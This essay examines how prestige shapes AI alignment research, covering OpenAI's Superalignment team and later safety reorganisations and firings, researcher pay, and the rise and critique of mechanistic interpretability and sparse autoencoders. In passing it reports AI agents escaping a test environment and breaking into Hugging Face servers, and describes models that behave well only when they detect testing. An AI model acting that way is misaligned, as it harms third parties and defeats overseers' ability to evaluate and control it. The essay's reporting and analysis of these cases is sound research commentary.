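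Forum discussion can also be more thorough than an overworked reviewer's report, but it is uneven. A few popular posts get detailed criticism while many careful ones get none, and readers outside the community can't easily tell which posts have survived scrutiny. Universities also give experts little credit for writing good criticism there.

Conference review has its own problems. ICML acknowledged this by giving its other 2025 position paper award to Jaeho Kim, Yunseok Lee and Seulki Lee for a paper describing a crisis in reviewing at AI conferences. They proposed formally recognizing good reviewers and letting authors rate their reviews, with safeguards against authors retaliating for a rejection. The Alignment Journal goes further in rewarding reviewers by naming and paying them.

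Most machine learning researchers post a preprint, a public draft of a paper, before or during review, and the Alignment Journal requires one. Other researchers can read the work immediately, so review delays only the official approval. For an alignment researcher, the main drawbacks of peer review are the time spent answering reviewers and rewriting, and the temptation to choose a question that reviewers will like.

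Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on the author. A famous researcher at a leading AI company will find readers without a conference's help. A student with no well-known co-authors has more to gain, especially where the judges don't see names, as on ICML's award committee. The Alignment Journal will help less in this respect because it requires a preprint with the authors' names on it, and reviewers may be more generous to a paper if they can see that it comes from someone well-known.

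## OpenAI's safety teams and the standing of safety work inside a company

Executives can raise a subject's standing inside their company much faster than a jury or a journal can raise it across a field, because they choose who leads the work and what resources it gets. They can also lower it quickly. OpenAI made alignment one of its most prominent research problems in July 2023, when it announced a team with a famous leader and promised it a large amount of computing power. It disbanded the team the following May.

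### The Superalignment team

OpenAI named the team Superalignment because it would work on superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than people. RLHF depends on people judging a system's answers, so it should stop working once people can't tell good answers from bad ones. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team would first build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher. The team would test that system, partly by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the team's methods caught them. It would then use vast amounts of computing power to have the system help align more capable ones. OpenAI hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years.

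Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet and was now OpenAI's chief scientist, made this his main research subject. He led the team with Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

OpenAI also used the announcement to try to recruit capabilities researchers. It told people who had succeeded in machine learning without working on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch". It called the problem one of the most important in technology and said newcomers could make enormous contributions.

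OpenAI also wanted to attract people outside the company, through *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Schmidt's philanthropic organisation reportedly supplied at least half the money. Academic labs, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. The stipend was about twice what a doctoral student might live on, and the fellowship carried the name of the company that had recently released ChatGPT.

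Advocates of prestige for alignment could hardly have asked for a better test of their idea, at least on paper.

### Leaders, computing power and the right to publish

Ambitious researchers care who leads a team because the leader argues for the team's resources and its members' promotions. Sutskever could do this better than almost anyone at OpenAI. He had also helped make deep learning respectable, so young researchers had reason to trust his judgment about which problem would matter next.

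Computing power is a sign of a team's status because every research group wants more than it can get, so executives have to show which work they value most when they divide it up. A team with more chips can run larger experiments, win more credit for the results and make a better case for its next request. This is a small-scale example of what Merton called cumulative advantage, and it works against a team that gets praise but few chips.

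Researchers at a company earn outside recognition by publishing. AI companies often keep their best capabilities results secret from competitors, so a safety team that can publish freely offers researchers a chance at recognition that a capabilities team may not. OpenAI said it planned to share Superalignment's results broadly.

That freedom may not extend to work that embarrasses the company. According to Fortune (2024), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told the magazine about a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person). He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was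 appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

### How Superalignment ended

Superalignment lost Sutskever, its most powerful leader, after less than five months. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to fire Altman, but OpenAI's staff rebelled and Altman returned within days. Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) that Sutskever then left the board, never returned to work and had no role in directing the team. People familiar with the team told Kahn that nobody else on it had enough political capital to argue successfully for its computing power.

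Half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never got close to 20% of the July 2023 total. Executives also routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets. Five sources said the problems got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while one said the team had faced them from the beginning.

OpenAI had not defined its promise clearly. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team could have been entitled to 20 units in its first year, 5 units, or only 1 or 2. The promise also excluded any computing power OpenAI acquired later. If the company's total doubled every year, 20 units would be 2.5% of it after three years.

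*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* puts the team's actual share of compute at 1–2%, often on the oldest hardware, but it is an unsigned summary and so a weak source. It is unclear whether the figure is a share of the 2023 total or of a later, larger one. The rejected requests are better evidence of the team's standing because they don't depend on how the 20% pledge is interpreted.

The team still produced some admired research. In a paper from December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, some of them wrongly, and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. They were testing whether a weak supervisor could bring out a strong model's abilities, as people might one day have to do with systems smarter than themselves. With the best method, GPT-4 performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, better than its supervisor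 but worse than it could with correct labels. Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company.

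Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work as its models became more powerful. They favoured testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones, and wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities". This is a reasonable approach to safety research, but it doesn't address the complaint about computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about that complaint.

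Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have been angry about losing their team. But by speaking, they risked losing their jobs or their shares in the company. At the time, departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that he was embarrassed by it.

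### The teams that followed

John Schulman, another co-founder, became OpenAI's alignment lead but left for Anthropic in August 2024. That year OpenAI created a mission alignment team to keep its development of AGI consistent with its stated mission of benefiting humanity. By February 2026 it had dissolved the seven-person team, according to a report relayed by Tech Brew (2026). Joshua Achiam, who led the team, said its research was wrapping up and became the company's "chief futurist".

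A larger reorganisation followed in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke left after two years as head of safety systems. OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that the company had made its safety organisation report to a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

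The Financial Times then reported that at the end of the same month OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, later added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in different groups are responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether that still counts as a team.

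Reorganising a safety team doesn't necessarily lower its status. Safety specialists who work alongside capabilities researchers may learn about problems earlier and have more influence on how the company trains its models, while a separate team can be easy to ignore, even with an impressive name. But frequent reorganisations make it hard to plan a career. Becoming known for work on a difficult problem can take several years, and a researcher needs some confidence that her team, or at least its budget, will last that long.

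Senior people at OpenAI still describe alignment as extremely important. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases an essay by Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, as calling alignment the core problem of AI research. OpenAI's chief scientists have stressed alignment's importance before and after the company disbanded Superalignment, so such statements are a poor guide to how much money and computing power the work will get.

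A board seat gives more formal power. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI, recently joined its board, according to Patel's interview with him, *Paul Christiano* (2026). In it, Christiano argued as a private citizen that AI labs should pause further algorithmic progress until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. OpenAI has given an important position to someone who openly wants companies to slow down. But board members can lose their seats in a conflict with management, as happened in November 2023.

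### Three dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Two of them had worked on the company's investigation of an incident that summer, when its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI had also asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

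OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026).

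The researchers described three different cases. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in more detail in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked IT to revoke it, but IT had not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, which mainly means that people can read a model's written reasoning and notice if it is planning something harmful. He said he had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before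 sharing documents. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

All three denied leaking information to a news site about new model designs that might be harder to monitor. They said the article had harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence, perhaps partly for legal reasons, and the researchers have an obvious interest in a favourable account. Both sides could be partly right. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way, and an employee can break an unclear rule while trying to follow it.

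OpenAI had previously fired two safety researchers over alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* names them as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on Superalignment, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner later said the company told him it had fired him rather than warned him because of a memo he had written about its security.

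Nobody seems to have compared how often OpenAI fires safety and capabilities researchers for mishandling information, so five cases don't show that it treats safety staff more harshly. But safety researchers may be more exposed to rules about sharing information, because auditors, academics and other companies all need information from them, while capabilities researchers can often do their whole job without talking to outsiders.

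Korbak, Wang and Balesni were well regarded in their field. Korbak had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy, Balesni had helped to found Apollo Research, and Wang had coined the term "pacing", which gave its name to a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed. OpenAI dismissed them despite this reputation. They warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak up. If they are right, the dismissals could make safety work less attractive, whether or not OpenAI had good reasons for them.

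### What the companies pay

The largest pay offers of 2025 went to people who could make AI systems more capable. Meta was recruiting for a new superintelligence lab, and in June Altman said it had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer said Altman was exaggerating how many people could expect such sums. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, reportedly accepted about $250 million over four years.

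Kidd guesses that many safety researchers at leading companies earn over $1 million a year. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, offering a salary of $555,000 plus shares that could easily be worth more than the salary.

Deitke's reported package was about 60 times Kidd's figure, but comparing one of the industry's most expensive recruits with an ordinary safety researcher exaggerates the gap. Most capabilities researchers earn far less than $62.5 million, and first jobs in safety and capabilities may pay nearly the same. The exceptional offers could still influence ambitious people, who tend to look at what the most successful researchers earn rather than the average.

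Meta's offers mostly reflected researchers' commercial value. A researcher who knows how to train a better model can save a company months in a race against competitors, while the benefits of a safer model go largely to people who will never pay for them. An alignment prize would have to be enormous to make up for this difference.

OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, worth about $7.5 million, was about 3% of Deitke's reported pay package. Researchers with grants from the project don't work for OpenAI, so they have more freedom to criticise it than Superalignment's members had. But an outside grant does little to raise the standing of safety staff inside the company.

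### Anthropic as a contrast

Anthropic began with people who left OpenAI in 2020, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive and another co-author of the paper on learning from human preferences. They had disagreed with OpenAI about safety, among other things. OpenAI's charter included a promise to help a competitor that was closer to building safe AGI. According to an account Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Amodei asked Altman to preserve this promise in a deal with Microsoft, then discovered a provision that let Microsoft block mergers. In this account, Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

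Several later moves suggest that safety researchers thought they would have better standing at Anthropic. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, to lead alignment research. Schulman said he was moving to concentrate on alignment, although he left Anthropic after about six months. Having founders with a background in safety could also help in disputes over resources, because a safety team depends less on one powerful protector if the chief executive understands its work.

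Amodei said in July 2025 that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to individuals because it paid people according to their level. If safety and capabilities researchers are on the same scale, the difference in their pay, one visible sign of a prestige gap, should be smaller there. However, Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how much computing power each group gets or who gets promoted, so outsiders can't check whether safety work has equal standing.

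The good standing of safety work at a company also doesn't settle whether a researcher should work there. *OpenAI's 'Alien Mind' Essay* (Parekh, 2026) mentions Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who decided to leave the industry in September 2026 because he feared that companies were racing to build self-improving systems nobody could control.

### Whether admired safety teams help companies build faster

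Some critics think safety teams mostly benefit the companies that employ them. Many talented researchers worry about AI and would hesitate to join a company that ignored its dangers. A famous safety team can persuade them to join, even if they will work on capabilities. It can also reassure customers and governments, and its research may improve the company's products, as RLHF did. On this view, making alignment more prestigious would let companies use alignment researchers' reputations while building dangerous systems faster.

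The Superalignment team's history gives this argument some support. OpenAI got publicity for its promise of computing power in July 2023, before it had to supply it, and the public learned of the shortage only after the team was gone. This doesn't prove that OpenAI made the promise for publicity. Sutskever seems to have taken the problem seriously, and executives may have intended to keep the promise and changed their minds only when they had to choose between safety experiments and products.

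The effect on recruitment could still favour safety. Suppose a company has 25 alignment researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, and its alignment team's reputation attracts 10 more alignment researchers and 20 more capabilities researchers. Alignment staff rise by 40% and capabilities staff by 2%. If progress depends on proportional changes in effort, alignment gains much more, even though most of the recruits work on capabilities. But the result depends on whether the new alignment researchers have enough computing power to run their experiments. If they don't, the company still gets 20 more capabilities researchers, while alignment gains very little. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the team's reputation makes governments less likely to regulate the company.

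Defenders of working at AI companies reply that alignment researchers need access to the strongest models. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described OpenAI as arguably the best place for leading researchers seriously worried about AI risk. The 2023 experiment with GPT-4 required access that few outsiders could have obtained. Korbak's work at OpenAI included finding out why the company's newest models had become harder to monitor, a problem someone with access only to the finished product might never notice.

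Companies could give outsiders some of this access without employing them. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident and published a detailed report in August 2026. According to Korbak and colleagues, Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. By November, Mowshowitz (2026) was referring to OpenAI's new "somewhat embedded evaluators" in *AI #195*. If such arrangements last, a researcher could study the strongest models without depending on the company for pay or promotion, though she would still depend on it for access and on employees who felt able to tell her what they knew.

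## How mechanistic interpretability became fashionable, and what that shows

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it. It is the best example of an alignment topic that became prestigious. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, called it "probably the most broadly respected direction in the field". Within about two years, some of the leading interpretability researchers had lost confidence in their area's most popular method.

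Anyone who runs a language model on their own computers can see every number inside it, but training sets those numbers, and nobody knows in advance what they do. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes mechanistic interpretability as the science of "reading an AI's mind". Researchers hope, for example, to find the circuits that make a model dishonest and redesign them.

### Induction heads

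A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. If the text so far is ABABA, the next token is probably B. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described parts of a model that help it make this prediction. As Saphra and Wiegreffe explain in *Mechanistic?* (2024), some heads search for an earlier A, and others attend to the token that came after it. If a text has already mentioned "Ada Lovelace", the same heads could help the model complete the name the next time "Ada" appears.

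Researchers can test an explanation like this by changing one part of the network and seeing whether the prediction changes, which they can't do nearly as precisely with a human brain. But induction heads are only one step in the process, and a complete explanation would also cover how the model detects the repeating pattern and how attending to the earlier B leads it to predict another B.

### Good problems, good papers and free pizza

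Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". He first used it publicly in a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021 in Distill, an online journal known for its interactive diagrams. Some of these researchers then moved to Anthropic and began a second series, on language models. They compared their work to reconstructing human-readable code from a finished computer program.

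Mechanistic interpretability appeals to people who like mathematics and programming. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, suggests that it draws "neats", the AI researchers who want tidy and complete explanations, more than "scruffies", who are content with messy systems that work. Much of the research also used fairly small models, so a student could discover something new without a company's computing power. The field was young and much was still unexplained, so she had a good chance of being the first to make a discovery.

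The field also offered money and mentors. Charities linked to effective altruism gave millions of dollars in grants, and MATS became a common way into the field for people from outside machine learning. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote a popular guide to the field and mentored MATS fellows. At some elite universities, student societies discussed interpretability and the risk of human extinction over meals, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the free pizza as part of the appeal.

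They were joking, but they were also explaining that established researchers had begun to call their own work mechanistic because students wanted advisers in the subject and funders wanted people to fund. The label became less informative as it spread. In its strictest sense it means research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, but people also use it for any study of a network's internals, for anything by members of a particular community, and for interpretability in general. Whether a paper is labeled mechanistic may therefore depend more on its authors' social ties than on their methods.

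Nobody has measured how much each attraction mattered. Fashion does not explain the whole boom, because many newcomers were also worried about AI and thought that understanding models would make them safer.

### Old methods with new names

Natural language processing researchers had been looking inside neural networks since at least 2016. They held their first workshop on this work in 2018, and their main conference added a track for it in 2020. Olah had coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from computer vision methods that highlighted the pixels that mattered most to a decision. When his colleagues moved on to language models, they entered a field where others already had similar aims and methods.

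The language researchers complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering things. One example was activation patching, which means copying some of a network's internal activity from one run into another to see which parts affect the answer. Nanda's guide credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Popular tutorials often began their history of the subject in 2021 or 2022, so many students had no easy way of knowing about the earlier work.

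According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Their work on induction heads supports this claim, because it explained how pairs of heads work together, while earlier studies had mostly described heads one at a time.

The language researchers were right about credit, though. A community that doesn't read earlier work credits the wrong people with being first, and its members can win admiration for reinventing something. The two communities also had little contact. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, which many language researchers didn't follow.

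### Sparse autoencoders and simpler tools

The problems with this separation became clearer with sparse autoencoders. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the model's activations by combining a few "features" from a long list. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to one idea, such as a city or an insult.

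Promising results from Anthropic in 2023 led to a rush of papers on sparse autoencoders. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they were the field's "hot topic" for a year and a half, but few studies rigorously compared their usefulness with that of standard methods. Most reported indirect measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the model's activations.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the prompt is probably harmful. The probes took little compute and did better. Other attempts to use sparse autoencoders, such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge, had also gone badly.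 In March 2025 the team said it was giving lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods did about as well as sparse autoencoders on several tasks where autoencoders had looked promising at first, such as spotting poor-quality data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the designs found only 7–9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them.

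The field could have anticipated some of this. In 2018 and 2019, language researchers found that some probing methods seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network, and they began to insist on better comparisons. A method for highlighting important pixels had also failed a similar test, because its pictures barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the network with random values. The linear probe that beat the sparse autoencoders was a standard tool of the older community.

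### Whether the emphasis was misguided

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement on extinction risk. He and Hiscott argue that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather, which nobody predicts by following individual molecules. A leading model takes up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

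Hendrycks and Hiscott also review about a decade of disappointments. In a 2023 study, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for a single task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained the model's performance less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott want the field's track record to determine how much attention it gets, not "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

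The track record is a better argument than the comparison with weather, since researchers can experiment on a neural network far more freely than on the atmosphere. Hendrycks also has a stake in the dispute, because he helped develop representation engineering, a rival approach that studies patterns across many neurons. One complaint that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote is that a paper of his on this approach ignored five years of earlier work.

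Google DeepMind's team partly agreed with the critics. In late 2025 it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward problems that seem necessary to solve for advanced AI to go well. The paper advises researchers to choose a proxy task, something they can measure on today's models that resembles a problem they care about. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing complicated ones only if those fail. It leaves room for curiosity-driven projects but suggests giving them a time limit.

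This was more a change of method than an exit. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, recorded in July 2025, Nanda said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He did not expect interpretability to give the robust guarantees some people want, but he still thought partial understanding was valuable. His interviewer, Wiblin, summarised the hope as recognising 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps.

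The best recent result that Nanda cites concerns models that realise they are being tested. Such a model may behave well only because of the test, so its developers learn little about how it will behave later. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes Anthropic's work on this problem in one of its Claude Sonnet models. Simple steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's activations to change its behaviour, worked better than more complex methods. The lie detector in the alignment paper that ICML honoured in 2026 was also a simple program that read activations. Looking inside models has therefore become useful for safety, but so far mostly with much cruder tools than those that made the field famous.

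Some defenders of interpretability make more ambitious claims. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei predicted that researchers could have something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He also argued that interpretability can help scientists understand the patterns that AI finds in DNA and proteins. These scientific benefits are real, but biologists could get them even if interpretability didn't make AI safe.

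Others think the pragmatic approach will drive out good science. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability researchers must compete on performance with people who don't do the extra work of looking inside the model, so projects survive because they score well, whether or not anyone understands the model better. This is a fair warning, but neither critic offers a way to tell a deep project from a merely fashionable one.

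### Judges who choose the next judges

The general worry about prestige is that it can sustain itself. When good work is hard to identify, researchers have a reason to do whatever work respected colleagues will recognise. Those who succeed become the next mentors, reviewers and grantmakers, and they tend to reward work like their own.

Suppose 60% of a field's senior researchers favour topic A and 40% favour topic B, though nobody knows which is more useful. Each young researcher needs approval from two of three randomly chosen seniors, who approve only work on their own favourite. This gives someone working on A a 65% chance of approval and someone working on B a 35% chance. If equal numbers apply from each topic and the successful ones become the next seniors, the share favouring A grows from 60% to 65%, then to 72%, 80% and 90% over four generations, even though nobody has learned anything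 more about either topic's usefulness.

Real judges are less partisan, but alignment is a small, close-knit field, which could make the problem worse. Transformer reports that the field's funders and researchers live and work in a handful of buildings in a few cities. A mentor at MATS may also review papers and advise a funder.

The early history of sparse autoencoders fits this pattern. A respected company published an exciting result, many people followed, and rigorous comparisons came later. But the fashion lasted only about a year and a half before leading researchers turned against it, apparently because they could test whether a method detected harmful prompts better than a linear probe, and everyone could accept the answer regardless of who had invented the method.

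Status still affected how quickly researchers changed their minds. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* had questioned whether this research was useful in 2023, and Hendrycks says he had been pointing out its limitations for years. But agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, thinks the turning point came when DeepMind's team said it was disappointed. That team had worked on the method, so its criticism was more credible than an outsider's, and it also had the standing to make people listen.

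The same team then called on other researchers to do pragmatic work with it. Students may follow this advice for the same reason they took up sparse autoencoders, which is that people they admire recommend the work and hire for it. The new fashion is probably healthier, since a proxy task can show that a popular method works poorly. But proxy tasks exist only for problems that today's models already have in some form.

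### Easy problems and visible problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a harsher criticism in his December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment*. He compares most safety researchers to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He thinks they choose problems they can make progress on instead of those that humanity's survival depends on.

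He imagines two newcomers in a programme such as MATS. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem in the Alignment Research Center's contest. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers. He gets some small, tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. Neither has to be dishonest or even care about status. If this happens often enough, most people in the field will be working on easy problems, whether or not those are the right ones.

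Wentworth adds that many newcomers flinch when they first see how hard a problem is, then find a reason to work on something easier. They often need little reason, because their friends act as if the easier work is useful. He wants to recruit people with about the ability and training of a physicist a few years past a PhD, and to put them in a community mostly separate from the present field. MATS's admissions formula works against recruiting such people because it gives less weight to research in distant subjects.

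Wentworth's account of selection is convincing, but it doesn't show that the popular work is useless. The essay assumes that it is and refers readers to arguments elsewhere. Critics argued that Bob's small results could eventually lead to progress on hard problems, as happened in capabilities research. Many academics disliked GPT-2 and considered such models shallow, but making them larger worked. In reply, Wentworth largely exempted interpretability, one of the field's most fashionable topics, from his criticism. He considered it among the better topics and thought it could plausibly handle the core problems of alignment if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

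A separate community of physicists would also need a way to judge its own work, or the same feedback loop could start again with fewer people judging.

In November 2025, Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, raised a different concern in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and governments can understand it, and argues that they probably won't release a system while they can see that a legible problem remains. They may well release one with illegible problems, because they don't notice them. Solving a legible problem could therefore do harm by bringing the release forward and leaving less time to solve the illegible ones.

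Suppose a company needs three years to fix the problems its leaders can see, and other researchers need four years to solve one the leaders can't see. The company then releases its AI system a year too early. If a prize attracts talented people to the visible problems and they finish in two years, the company releases the system two years too early. Dai thinks making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists his examples, including the danger that advanced AI will concentrate power and the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research.

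Readers doubted that leaders would wait. About a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot Grok, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If companies release their systems anyway, solving a visible problem makes those systems safer. People may also overlook some problems because they aren't important. And progress on a visible problem may be needed before anyone can solve a hidden one, which is how Dai himself summarises Paul Christiano's case for RLHF.

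Even if Dai is wrong about release dates, his argument suggests that prestige is least likely to help the most neglected problems. He expects problems that leaders can't understand to be harder for researchers and funders to understand too, and a prize jury would probably overlook the same ones.

### What safety researchers published

Interpretability's share of safety papers fell in Silva's count of papers at ten conferences, though it should have grown if the fashion for interpretability had crowded out other topics. The table compares interpretability with agent foundations, which is theoretical research on what goal-directed agents are and how they reason, and with more practical work on attacking, testing and constraining models. Paper counts marked "about" are calculated from the published percentages.

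| Topic | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 papers (55.9%) | about 417 (32.5%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 papers (17.6%) | about 8 (0.6%) |
| Attacking, testing and constraining models | about 6 (18%) | about 770 (60%) |
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |

Interpretability did not shrink. It grew about 22-fold, while safety papers as a whole grew 38-fold. Agent foundations hardly grew at all.

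The 2020 percentages are unreliable because they rest on so few papers. If two of the six agent foundations papers had gone into another category, that topic's share would have been 12%. The interpretability figures cover every way of studying how models work, not only the mechanistic kind. Because Silva counted only main conference papers, the figures for the early years leave out most of the mechanistic boom, which took place online. Some alignment researchers argued against formal publication because they feared it would speed up capabilities research.

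These shares are weak evidence about prestige. ChatGPT made work on attacks and defences easier to do and more useful to companies, so that work could have grown quickly even if people admired it no more than interpretability. Silva did not compare topics by citations or awards, which would be better evidence.

The figures count against the simplest version of the worry, in which everyone crowds into the most admired topic. They fit Wentworth's version better, because agent foundations is hard to test and slow to produce results, and it almost disappeared from these conferences. But researchers may also have left the field because they decided it wasn't working, or because it seemed to have little to do with language models. The Alignment Journal, which is meant for theory of this kind, may show how much of it people would write if they had somewhere suitable to publish.

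Almost 94% of the safety papers in Silva's count relied on automated metrics, which machine learning researchers already knew how to judge.
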